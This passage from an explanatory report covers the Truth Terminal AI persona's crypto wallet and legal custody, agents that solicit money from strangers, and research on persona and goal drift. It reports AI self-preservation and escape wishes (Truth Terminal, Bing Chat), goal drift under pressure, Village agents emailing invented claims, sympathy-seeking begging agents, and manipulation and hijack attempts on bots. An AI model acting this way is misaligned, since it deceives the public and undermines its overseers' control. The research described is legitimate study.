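| Date | Value on paper | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | $1 million, GOAT only | Lazar |
| Late October 2024 | About $9.4 million | Unchained |
| December 2024 | About $37.5 million | All Global News |
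| 23 January 2025 | $43 million | Vasileva |
| Peak, 2025 | About $50 million or $66 million | Walker |

Walker gives both peak figures in the same article, the lower for the bot's "crypto wallet" and the higher for its "crypto holdings", so the higher figure may include coins at other addresses. MDZ repeats the $66 million. Either peak figure could be right, depending on which coins were counted and when.

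Most of this money was hard to turn into cash. Vasileva warns that selling the gifts would have essentially killed the projects behind them. One gift, of a coin called BORI, accounted for over $25 million of the $43 million. In January 2025, Ayrey agreed to sell 15 million coins of Fartcoin, another memecoin that grew out of the bot's posts, privately rather than on the open market. They were worth about $22 million at the market price of $1.45. Vasileva doesn't say what the buyer paid, but buyers who promise to hold a volatile coin for a long time normally expect a discount.

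Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey made the sale conditional on the buyer holding the coins responsibly. About $7.4 million of Fartcoin stayed in the wallet for expenses and the bot's development. Ayrey also planned to hold more GOAT, and soon afterwards someone exchanged 902,374 Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, according to CoinGape. Many traders assumed the buyer was connected to Truth Terminal, but nobody confirmed it.

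Neither Walker's October 2025 article nor MDZ's June 2026 article gives a current total for the wallet. Vasileva estimated that it held about 0.5% of all GOAT coins. If it still held that share in October 2025, when all GOAT was worth about $80 million, its GOAT was worth roughly $400,000. The same share would have been worth $6.5 million at GOAT's $1.3 billion peak. The wallet's other coins were mostly less established than GOAT, so the whole wallet was probably worth a small fraction of its peak value by then. Anyone can look up the balances, but the last price of a coin that hardly trades may be far from what the wallet's holdings would sell for.

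### What money adds to continuity

Keeping a persona running between sessions takes money, mainly for computers and people. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that the foundation Ayrey set up for Truth Terminal can hire a team and buy GPUs, the processors that run language models.

The bot's running costs aren't public, but a made-up budget shows how much staff could add. If renting a machine for a model of its size cost $3,000 a month and two employees cost $20,000, Andreessen's grant would pay for the machine alone for almost 17 months, but for the machine and staff for little more than two. An operator who works for nothing, as Ayrey did at first, can therefore keep a persona running on small donations, while one with a staff needs a steady income or a large reserve.

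On paper, $43 million would cover the same budget for more than 150 years. If Ayrey could turn only a tenth of it into cash, it would last about 15 years. A memecoin reserve also tends to lose value when the public loses interest in the character, which is when the persona would need the money most.

The coins also gave strangers a reason to care whether the bot kept posting. GOAT's value depends on people remembering Truth Terminal, so its holders stood to gain by quoting it, replying to it and correcting anyone who thought it had gone quiet. But people also spammed Ayrey's account with accusations of fraud, and many traders wanted a quick price rise more than a character that lasted for years.

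Money seems to have mattered less to the account's survival than these incentives suggest. By October 2025 GOAT had lost about 94% of its peak value, but the bot was still posting, so the character probably didn't depend on the coin's price. Ayrey's own commitment and the reserve he built up while prices were high probably mattered more.

### The Truth Collective and the law

A language model can't legally own a wallet. A program could control money in practice, because a blockchain checks only whether a payment carries the right keys. But courts and tax offices look for a person or an organisation, and for Truth Terminal that was Ayrey. According to Pandey, a review found him legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the overall management.

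He therefore risked owing tax on coins he couldn't sell. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him an outsized tax bill based on the assets' paper value. If a hypothetical country taxed gifts at 30% of their value on arrival, someone who received coins worth $10 million would owe $3 million. If the coins then lost 94% of their value before the recipient could sell them, the sale would raise only $600,000 to pay that bill.

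Lazar wrote in October 2024 that Ayrey planned to give the bot legal authority over its wallet, and doubted that this would satisfy the American tax authorities. By January 2025 Ayrey had decided that a foundation would hold the wallets and the intellectual property. In a statement that Coinlive reproduces in translation, he called this a short-term guardianship of sorts, meant to protect the bot from interference and help it achieve its goals. The final aim was a sovereign entity that answered only to its own expectations. He also assembled a council of humans to act as what CoinGape called the bot's "agents, advocates, and training data", so the people who approve its spending may also influence its character.

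Walker calls the organisation the Truth Collective and says it will hold the bot's assets until the law lets AIs own property. Reports differ on how far the plan has got. Dodge wrote in March 2025 that the foundation already let the bot enter into contracts through human custodians. In October 2025 Walker said the Collective "will be a non-profit" and that Ayrey was still building it. MDZ wrote in June 2026 that Ayrey had created it to manage the assets. The simplest explanation is that a legal body has existed since early 2025, but transferring the assets and gaining non-profit status took longer.

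Dodge describes the power to make contracts as a step towards legal personhood for the bot, but in law the bot still can't own anything, including itself. The legal owner has changed, or is changing, from one man to an organisation that humans run:

| Period | Who could move the money | Who was legally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Ayrey, after consulting the bot | Ayrey |
| December 2024 | Ayrey and the council together | Ayrey |
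| From January 2025 | Humans acting for the foundation | The foundation, as Ayrey planned it |

A foundation helps the persona last because it can sign a lease, employ an engineer and replace a director, and it doesn't die with its founder. It can also write the bot's wishes into its rules, but someone would have to find out what those wishes were by questioning the model, whose answers depend on what it has just read. Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered Ayrey all its memecoin money, for example. Custodians would have to either leave it with nothing or override its stated wishes with their own judgement.

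According to Lazar, an AI agent currently counts, legally and morally, as software operated by the person who deploys it. He asks whether an agent that supported itself for years and could gain and lose money should count as a separate entity, and whether people should be able to sue it for defamation. Utah and Idaho already have laws against recognising an AI as a legal person.

A US appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so posts that a model wrote alone might belong to nobody, but Ayrey could argue that he selected and shaped them. The foundation would have a stronger claim to the account, the fine-tuned model and any trademarks.

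### Imitators with coins of their own

AIs had inspired coins before Truth Terminal. TURBO, which dates from May 2023, was designed and launched entirely by an AI, according to Squiffs, and Lazar mentions an AI account called Fi whose coin never took off. After GOAT, developers began to launch characters and coins together. This changed the incentives, because the people running a character usually profited from its coin too, whereas a stranger had created GOAT.

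Three of the best-known examples appeared in late 2024. The agent aixbt read posts about crypto on X and published its own market commentary. Zerebro was a character in the style of Truth Terminal, and its developer fine-tuned it partly on Infinite Backrooms conversations. Luna was an animated singer who streamed live and could send coins to her followers from her own wallet. Their coins all peaked around the turn of the year and had lost roughly 90% of their value by April 2025.

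In March 2025 someone broke into aixbt's control dashboard and had the agent send away about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000, without needing to persuade the model of anything. Truth Terminal was less exposed to this kind of theft because a thief with access to its program would still have needed Ayrey to move any money. Lazar reports that many people tried to talk Truth Terminal into sending them money, and calls these attempts pointless for the same reason.

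### Agents that ask strangers for $20

In the summer of 2026, agents from iLands, the platform whose characters had been writing to researchers, began asking strangers for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, reports that the site's staff had received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. Some agents offered to write articles or check facts, and one scheme let the customer "name any street on Earth". Many said they needed the money to survive.

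One agent, Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. It said every action used up some of its token budget, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture, apparently AI-generated, showed what looked like a child. Tangermann took the picture as an attempt to gain sympathy, though he doesn't establish who chose it.

The threat was probably less immediate than it sounded. Yun also wrote that its service listing had gone 26 days without an order. If it had been running throughout without outside income, then its tokens had been paid for by iLands, by the user who created Yun, or by other agents on the platform. Running out of tokens also wouldn't necessarily destroy the character. If the platform keeps its files, someone could buy more tokens later and the next session could continue from its notes.

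Begging can pay even if almost everyone ignores it. If an email costs two cents to write and send, the agent breaks even when one recipient in a thousand sends $20. At ColonistOne's costs of $80 to $100 a month, that would run an agent for about a week. The political scientist Kevin Munger had told Walker a year earlier that Truth Terminal pointed to how people would soon use such tools, which was "to convince people to send their owners money."

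## Measurements of how well character and goals last

Files and money can keep a program running for years, but its character may still change. Researchers check for this by giving a model the same question or task at different points in a long session, after restarts or after a change of model, and comparing the results. The studies below tested coding assistants, simulated fund managers and a few little-known agents, not Truth Terminal or Neuro-sama, so applying the results to famous personas takes some inference. The academic papers are all preprints or technical reports.

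### How the default character changes during long work

A commercial model asked for its favourite programming language at the start of a chat will often answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of real programming it may name Python and praise it. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of change in 57 recorded sessions that 29 people had donated from their work with the programming assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI.

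To test a session at a given point, the researchers copied the context window, added one unrelated question, recorded the answer and discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and number of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's manner) without seeing the preceding text.

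drift gap = average score after filler − average score after real work

If a model scored 3 on every answer after filler, a gap of 0.30 would mean that one answer in ten fell to 0 after real work.

In the main comparison, 23 models read the same session of 1,242 user turns and answered five questions about themselves as programmers at 12 points in it. This gave only 60 answers per model after real work, and only five for Kimi K2.6, which was tested at a single point. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Among models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which became slightly more assistant-like, to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1's gap was close to zero, so models from the same company can differ greatly. In a later round with newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

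Across the 57 sessions, the gap in manner was already there at the first point measured and shrank a little afterwards, so the manner didn't wear away gradually. When the program replaced older text with a summary, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average over 169 summaries. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in scrambled order, shifted the answers about as much as the session's text in its original order. Answers to questions about what the model is still scored close to 3, so models became more willing to state preferences while continuing to describe themselves as AI assistants.

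The size of the change depends a lot on the judge. The main judge's scores gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 over all 57 sessions. When five different models did the scoring, some found a change in the opposite direction, and the pooled figure was about 1% of the scale. Word counts support the main judge's result, since phrases such as "I prefer" became more common and disclaimers became rarer. But all 23 models in the main comparison had read a transcript that Claude wrote, so the others may partly have been copying Claude's manner. The change is probably real for some models, but its size is uncertain.

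In this study, the default assistant drifted towards having opinions, which the operator of an opinionated persona might welcome. Ding and colleagues pushed it back with about 78 tokens of text reminding the model that it was an assistant without preferences. Operators could try the same with a short reminder of their persona, though nobody in this study tested that. The benefit may also have little to do with the persona, because in a separate test of following format instructions, a reminder with the same structure but no mention of a persona worked just as well.

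### Whether an agent keeps to its goal

Goal drift is easier to score when the agent has money to spend. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, simulated an investment firm with a language model as portfolio manager. The system prompt gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each available stock served one of these goals. The researchers then used news articles and emails from stakeholders to push the agent toward the opposite goal, without ever ordering it to switch.

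The researchers measured drift by subtracting the share of the budget the agent put into the right stocks under pressure from the share it put there without pressure. An agent that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2. They tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and ran each condition 20 times. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When it added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions, drift nearly disappeared.

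Agents had more trouble returning to their original goal after a detour than resisting pressure. In another version of the experiment, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 rounds (over 90,000 tokens) as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then recognise that this phase was over and switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 rounds. Agents failed more often by keeping the stocks they had bought during the detour than by buying more.

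Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing what was in the agent's context window. First they replaced the detour with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction explains little. Then they kept the detour but replaced the agent's own messages with random strings. Agents drifted more when there were more of these strings, which suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this result weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

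If the explanation is right, it should also apply to a public persona whose old posts are still in its context window. The posts would serve as examples that help the persona keep its manner, but after a long side project they would also make it harder to return to its original aim.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation ten times per condition, and every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds. (This is a different Menon from the one who proposed spreading identity over six files.) They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on usually identified the right goal but didn't fully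 act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept to the goal, and in a harder version with a 32-round detour, only GPT-5.1 did.

If an operator replaces a persona's model with a better one but keeps the persona's notes and history, the new model may continue the old model's mistakes.

Changing the instructions may not be enough either. In another test, a model first pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An edit to SOUL.md could fail in the same way if a long record of the old behaviour is still in the context window, even after the program has loaded the new version.

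Both studies rely mainly on one simulated market. Menon and colleagues added a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, and concluded that the effect of an inherited record varies greatly with the setting. Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini kept to its goal reliably only when the prompt stated that existing holdings counted too. A persona's aims are usually much vaguer than a fund manager's, and nobody could calculate a drift score for a directive like Void's "to exist".

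### A persona that reverts after its session resumes

The best evidence on restarts came from a fault in a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised version of OpenClaw. In February 2026, its user sent it an ordinary greeting on Discord. The agent answered as though Paul were someone else and claimed that it couldn't send messages there. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reconstructs the incident.

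The program had been sending the agent heartbeats, scheduled prompts to check whether anything needs doing. Fraile Navarro first suspected that so many automatic exchanges had pushed the persona out. But when he repeated the exchanges with the persona text in the system prompt, the agent never failed in 46 attempts, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word.

The cause was that the software put the persona text into the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one test the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The earlier messages, in which the agent had spoken as Paul, were still in the context window.

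| Persona text in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Only on the first turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| Only on the first turn | A conversation with a person, rich in references to the persona | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Missing, then restored for the test message | Heartbeats | 10 of 10 sessions worked again |

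The agent failed in all ten sessions with just one heartbeat, and more heartbeats didn't make failure more likely. The third row shows that conversation can sustain a persona for a while without the text. But unlike the heartbeats, that conversation involved a person and was about the persona, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

The reversion was also hard to see from outside. When the user contradicted the agent, as had happened in the original incident, it went back to normal conversation in 13 of 37 cases. In one of the other cases, it replied, "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me." Fraile Navarro then asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and most of the others said they were Claude. All 17 agents that had the persona text throughout answered as Paul. When the test greeting left out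 the name Paul, all ten agents replied without any visible sign of trouble, then identified themselves as Claude when asked.

He changed the scoring of these answers after the coders disagreed over replies such as "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood", which mention both the persona and the model. Under the original scoring, the result was 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the change doesn't affect the conclusion. But the experiments used only one agent, one model and one program, and they compressed the heartbeats into a short time.

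OpenClaw's developers have since made the program reload the persona text on every turn, but older versions and an optional legacy setting still have the fault. It would be easy to miss in a public persona, because followers seldom ask an account who it is and the default character can write a plausible post under the persona's name. A persona trained into the weights, like Truth Terminal's, is less vulnerable to this fault, although nobody has run this test on one.

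### Which part carries the character

Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, to compare three possible sources of character. A program woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. One control agent used the default files and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the others, four had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had different rules on independence and memory.

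The identity files produced the largest differences. Oracle, an agent whose file told it to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while Explainer averaged 261. Contrarian used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, three times as many as the control agent. The table gives the lowest and highest average in each of the three groups, all of which include the control agent.

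| What differed | Words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 92 to 216 | 11 to 20 | 1 to 8 |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 11 | 4 to 11 |

These ranges depend on how extreme the settings were. If Wilson and colleagues had written four milder identity files, the first row might look more like the second. The wake-up prompt could also have strengthened the files' effect, since it told the first group to engage according to their SOUL.md personality and the second group only to engage with the platform. The published results are averages for the whole week, so they don't show whether Oracle was still as terse on the seventh day as on the first.

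The results for memory are hard to interpret. Two agents had their files wiped before every session. One joined 11 communities, while the agent with the same rules and a working memory joined 4. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the wiped agent explored more because it hadn't formed habits. But the other wiped agent joined fewer communities than its counterpart with memory, 5 compared with 8. With only one agent per setting, chance could explain both differences.

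Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, looked more closely at Ada's 4,200-token identity text. Ada is a research assistant that runs on Claude Sonnet. The text lists values, describes a voice and includes six sample replies from real sessions. Tanner asked the model seven questions with and without the text, repeating each one 50 times.

In another check with 200 repetitions, he asked for a status update on Ada's current research. The replies had 55 different openings with the identity text and only one without it. This comparison may overstate the gain in variety, because the plain model has no research to report and would be expected to give a stock answer. Many of the 55 openings were also probably variations on one gesture, since 94% of the replies with the identity text in the main run began with the same stage direction, "*sets".

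Tanner also calculated how far the identity text moved the openings for each question:

*d* = √(*H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*))

*P* and *Q* are the distributions of openings with and without the text, *M* is their average, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The value of *d* ranges from 0, when the two sets of openings are identical, to √(ln 2), or about 0.83, when they have no opening in common. It was at that maximum for the request for a status update, but 0.28 for the request that Ada prove it had a persistent identity. Tanner concludes that an identity text has the most effect where training has not given the model a set answer.

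The reported *d* of 0.28 doesn't match his own counts, however. With the identity text, 78% of the replies to that question began with "I", and without it 94% began with "This". Those counts imply a *d* of at least 0.55, unless they come from a different run. The contrast between the two kinds of question is therefore probably smaller than he reports.

He withdrew another result himself. Ada's character had seemed to weaken once the window held 143,000 tokens or more of other text, but he had filled it by repeating the same passage of bureaucratic prose. With varied text, he found no change up to 150,000 tokens. Like the results of Arike and colleagues, this suggests that the kind of text in the window matters more than the amount.

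In a preliminary test, ten turns of flattering, compliant conversation suppressed Ada's usual manner, and inserting the identity text again didn't bring it back. Paul recovered as soon as Fraile Navarro restored the missing text. This may be because Paul's context window contained only empty check-ins, while Ada's contained ten turns that pushed against its character. Tanner didn't run a control, so he can't say whether some other single message would have worked. He also scored the quality of Ada's answers himself, which makes his study the weakest evidence in this section.

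### Habits in the AI Village

The AI Village has a longer record than any of these experiments. According to Binksmith, the program prompts each agent after every 40 actions to save whatever it will need, adds this to the end of the agent's memory document, and starts a new session. When the document gets too long, the agent rewrites it, and the program rejects a drastically shorter version. An agent can also submit a question about a past period, and another model reads the full transcript to answer it. Agents keep their documents when the operators set a new goal.

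Agents' goals therefore change much more often than their memories. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December of that year. The habits that lasted from one goal to the next were often bad ones. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 kept neglecting the assigned goal and worked on spreadsheets for weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for two weeks as if it were trapped, and published a plea for help, when it had only been clicking in the wrong places. Anthropic's Claude agents exaggerated. They tried to send about 300 emails, most with invented claims about partnerships or how many people used their work.

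The habits seen in each company's models may have explanations other than a lasting character. Tekofsky notes that each model had one agent with one memory, so nobody can separate the model's habits from those produced by that agent's history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had recorded a series of supposed software errors in its memory, so it began later sessions with notes that made the next misplaced click look like another bug. The habits may also be specific to particular versions. GPT-5.2 didn't abandon its goals for spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro dealt with setbacks without expressing distress.

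The Village's two Claude Opus 4.5 agents would allow a better comparison, because they had the same weights but separate memories. The charity has released more than a year of transcripts, so researchers could check whether the two developed different characters.

In spring 2025, four agents in the Village raised about $2,000 for charity, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought in most of it. This is weak evidence about whether agents can keep to a goal on their own, because human viewers could still write in the agents' chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck and sometimes sent them off on unrelated errands. The operators closed the chat later that year.

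The later agents stayed on task for longer. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been in the Village for months, completed 8. Opus 4.5 was new to the Village and had a much shorter memory document, so its advantage most likely came from the model.

### What survives a change of model

Companies eventually retire the commercial models that most personas run on. An AI Village agent usually leaves when its model is retired, though agents that the operators retired themselves can return with their memories intact. Void, by contrast, kept its memory when Pfiffer moved it to a newer model.

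*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) supports Pfiffer's approach by defining an agent as an identity record, a private memory and a body, which means its code, tools and prompts. The model, the computer and the chat service are replaceable. When an agent is moved, the old copy stops accepting work, and the program saves a checkpoint of its state. The program then checks the saved files, connects them to the new model or computer, loads them, and runs further checks before the new copy resumes. From then on, the old copy may not act, even if it comes back online.

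The last rule covers duplicates, which have the same files and an equal claim to be the original. Zhao and Zhao define the successor as the copy that the responsible people have approved. The rule depends on everyone's cooperation, because someone with a stolen copy and working passwords could ignore it.

The researchers tested the method with their own program, Enoch. One agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5, and finally from the chat service Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and 22 old task numbers came through intact. In a second test, a small calculation moved from Codex to another assistant, Muse, and back. All five trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that stayed in one place. The researchers supervised every run.

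These tests show that the files arrive and the new model can read them. The tasks were simple sums, and the agent only had to recall its name and a few stored words, so nearly any model would have passed. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same afterwards.

The Moltbook experiment suggests that a persona's voice would probably change if its model were replaced. Wilson and colleagues gave the same default files to five models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 92 words per post and joined eight communities, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 216 words per post and joined five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 stayed in the general one. The files contained little about style, however, and a more specific file might keep the voice steadier. Menon and colleagues found that a new model can pick up old goals from the record, so a persona could keep its aims after a replacement and still sound noticeably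 different.

### What remains when one part is gone

The table removes one part at a time and gives the closest test or documented case for each. "No evidence" means the studies and cases described so far include neither. The first row covers a persona whose character is in the weights, and the second covers one that depends on files.

| Part removed | Voice and manner | Aims and skills | Public record and audience |
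|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Commercial model, replaced by another | Changes: 92 to 216 words per post with the same files | Files and tasks survive; some models also continue old drift | Void kept its account |
| Identity text | Default character answered in most of Paul's sessions; the persona returned with the text | No evidence | No evidence |
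| Self-written notes | Agents with wiped memories wrote 66 and 93 words per post; the control agent wrote 92 | Island agent lost one building technique and kept its other skills | No evidence |
| Operator | No evidence | No evidence; Village agents still get a few messages a week | MJ Rathbun's posts stayed online after its operator stopped it |
| Public account | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
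| Money | Truth Terminal was still posting after GOAT lost about 94% of its peak value | Its website still listed its old goals | Nearly 250,000 followers a year after the boom |

The last row describes a fall in the coin's price. Truth Terminal still had a reserve and an operator, and there is no evidence on what happens to a persona that runs out of money.

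## Whose goals the persona pursues

According to Walker, Truth Terminal told Andreessen in July 2024 that it wanted a grant partly for "a chance to escape into the wild". It later posted that it was probably a person and should have the right "to make my own decisions about how I am used". Ayrey doesn't take everything the bot writes at face value. He told Walker that it claims to be sentient but has also claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey himself.

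A wish the persona expresses could belong to the model, to the character it plays, to Ayrey, or to no one. Whose wish it is affects what the account would do if Ayrey left or its prompts changed, and who should be held responsible for the account now.

### The role-play reading

On the role-play reading, what a model writes and does in character shows the character's goals and not the model's own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that a chatbot program gives the model something like a script with a description of one of the speakers, and the model continues it as its training text suggests such a speaker would. The paper calls the model and the program that samples from it the simulator, and argues that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. It also rejects the idea that a prompt that gets round a chatbot's restrictions reveals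 what the model really wants, arguing that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down."

The best illustration in Shanahan and colleagues' paper is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person who had picked an object couldn't do this. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise doesn't commit to a single character. At any moment many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some out.

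One way to check a persona's stated goals is to ask for them many times from the same starting text. If a bot says it wants a yacht in one answer and a forest in the next, neither answer reflects a settled goal. A consistent answer is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the prompt describes a character with that goal.

This reading easily explains a persona's wish to survive. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues point out that most characters who write "I" in the training text are humans with lives to lose, and that films often show AIs turning on people to save themselves. A model continuing a conversation in which someone threatens an AI has plenty of examples to follow.

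It's unclear what a character like Truth Terminal would be trying to save if it tried to preserve itself. It might be the hardware, the process that runs all its conversations, one particular conversation, or a saved state that someone could restore later. Truth Terminal's "escape into the wild" could also mean several things, such as copying its weights to a computer Ayrey doesn't control, posting without his approval, or having its own income, and each would take different steps.

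Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models. They say it is unclear how well the account fits models with further training, where the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Truth Terminal and the commercial models behind the other main personas have all had such training.

### Later versions of the reading

AI companies now deliberately train one character into their models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, as it does with a character in a novel, and knowing them helps predict what the system will do, even if the model itself has no goals.

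Marks and colleagues give an example of how a goal can come from fiction. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in its training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but an AI that takes over the world to make them is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Escape is at least as common in stories about AI, so a persona that says it wants to escape may also be repeating what AIs in those stories say.

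Another result fits the role-play reading less neatly. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that a coin flip would decide the model's task, with heads meaning a probability problem and tails a plan for poisoning a city's water. The text broke off just before the outcome. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across 50 variants of the test, the model from before the later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. So further training can give a model a preference that shows up even when it isn't writing the trained character's lines. Nobody has run such a test on Truth Terminal.

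Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything besides the character has goals. The possibilities they describe range from an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons to something like an operating system, which runs characters but has no goals of its own. They also describe a "router", a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, which training might produce. A model trained to hold people's attention might switch characters until one held it. The system as a whole would then be seeking attention even if none of its characters were.

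Philosophers have also asked what, if anything, a model's mental states would belong to. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) think the best existing answer is the model as it runs in a single conversation, though they take two newer answers that include the persona just as seriously. Jonathan Birch has objected that the lasting speaker is an illusion, because little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward internal results it computed for earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, a model of Truth Terminal's size, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens.

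Whatever happens within a single conversation, the results of the model's internal computation normally disappear when the session closes. The next session can recompute them only for text that the program loads again. A wish that Truth Terminal expressed for over a year must therefore have lasted in its weights, in stored text, or in the people around it.

### The dispute over Truth Terminal

The most dismissive view is that we can learn a lot about crypto culture from the GOAT affair and very little about AI, because the bot planned nothing, a stranger made the coin, and traders sent gifts in the hope of publicity. Nothing in the published record contradicts this. Marks and colleagues describe agency as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome, and no one has produced any reasoning by the bot about how a coin might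 come to exist. The grant is harder to fit with this view because the bot asked someone who could pay, named amounts, and said what the money was for. That looks more like pursuing a goal, though we don't know how many drafts Ayrey chose from.

Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist who founded a platform for building AI agents, told Walker that the audience wants to suspend its disbelief. He considers this good practice for a time when such characters might be real. Today's models, he said, don't want anything and are "kind of dead" when they aren't answering a prompt. Shanahan and Singler explain that the model lies dormant after each reply until more text arrives, so if it writes "I often think about human history", the phrase can't refer to thinking between replies. They were describing the systems of early 2024 and say the limit isn't fundamental.

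Stelzer is right that nothing in the model can scheme while nobody is running it. But a person in dreamless sleep isn't pursuing anything either, and we still say that she wants to finish her degree, because she will go back to it when she wakes. Whether a persona goes back to its goals depends on what the next session loads. If a program runs the model every 20 minutes, as in the Moltbook experiment, the gaps matter little in practice.

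Lazar calls Ayrey "the agent's agent", someone who acts for the bot after consulting it. But Ayrey has far more power over the bot than an ordinary agent has over a client, because he can restart it until it gives a different answer. Although Lazar doesn't think the bot acted wholly autonomously, he sees the affair as an early sign of an economy with AI actors, since it began with exchanges between Truth Terminal, another AI account called Fi, and bots that promote coins. This view doesn't depend on calling Ayrey an agent, because bots can trade and advertise without wanting anything. Newer agents also need less help, and ColonistOne and the iLands characters wrote to strangers themselves.

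Ayrey's own view is less settled. He told CIP that the model is "certainly agentic" because its humour persuaded him to act on its behalf, but he added that its ideas also moved people to make coins and that the bot works by him choosing among branches. He told Walker that when he chooses among its answers, he tries to follow what the AI seems to mean and not his own taste, saying "I can't cheat." He may be honest about this and still mistaken, because when the drafts disagree, he has to decide what the AI means. His being persuaded doesn't prove that the model is an agent either, since a novel can also change what people do. His interviewer, Zarinah Agnew, suggested that groups produce agency together, and Ayrey said he was coming to the same conclusion. That describes the causes well, but it could also let everyone avoid blame.

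Shanahan and Singler describe the case as "hyperstition", meaning a fiction that helps make itself real. The term comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a 1990s group at the University of Warwick. Their example is the bot's vow to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until he existed, which a reader fulfilled by making the coin. The concept explains how a bot that couldn't create a coin still got one. It is much less useful for prediction, because the bot also said it wanted to buy Andreessen, and nobody has made that happen. A memecoin is one of the easiest fictions to make real, since it takes a few minutes to create and its price comes from other people's interest.

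### Real effects and sincere goals

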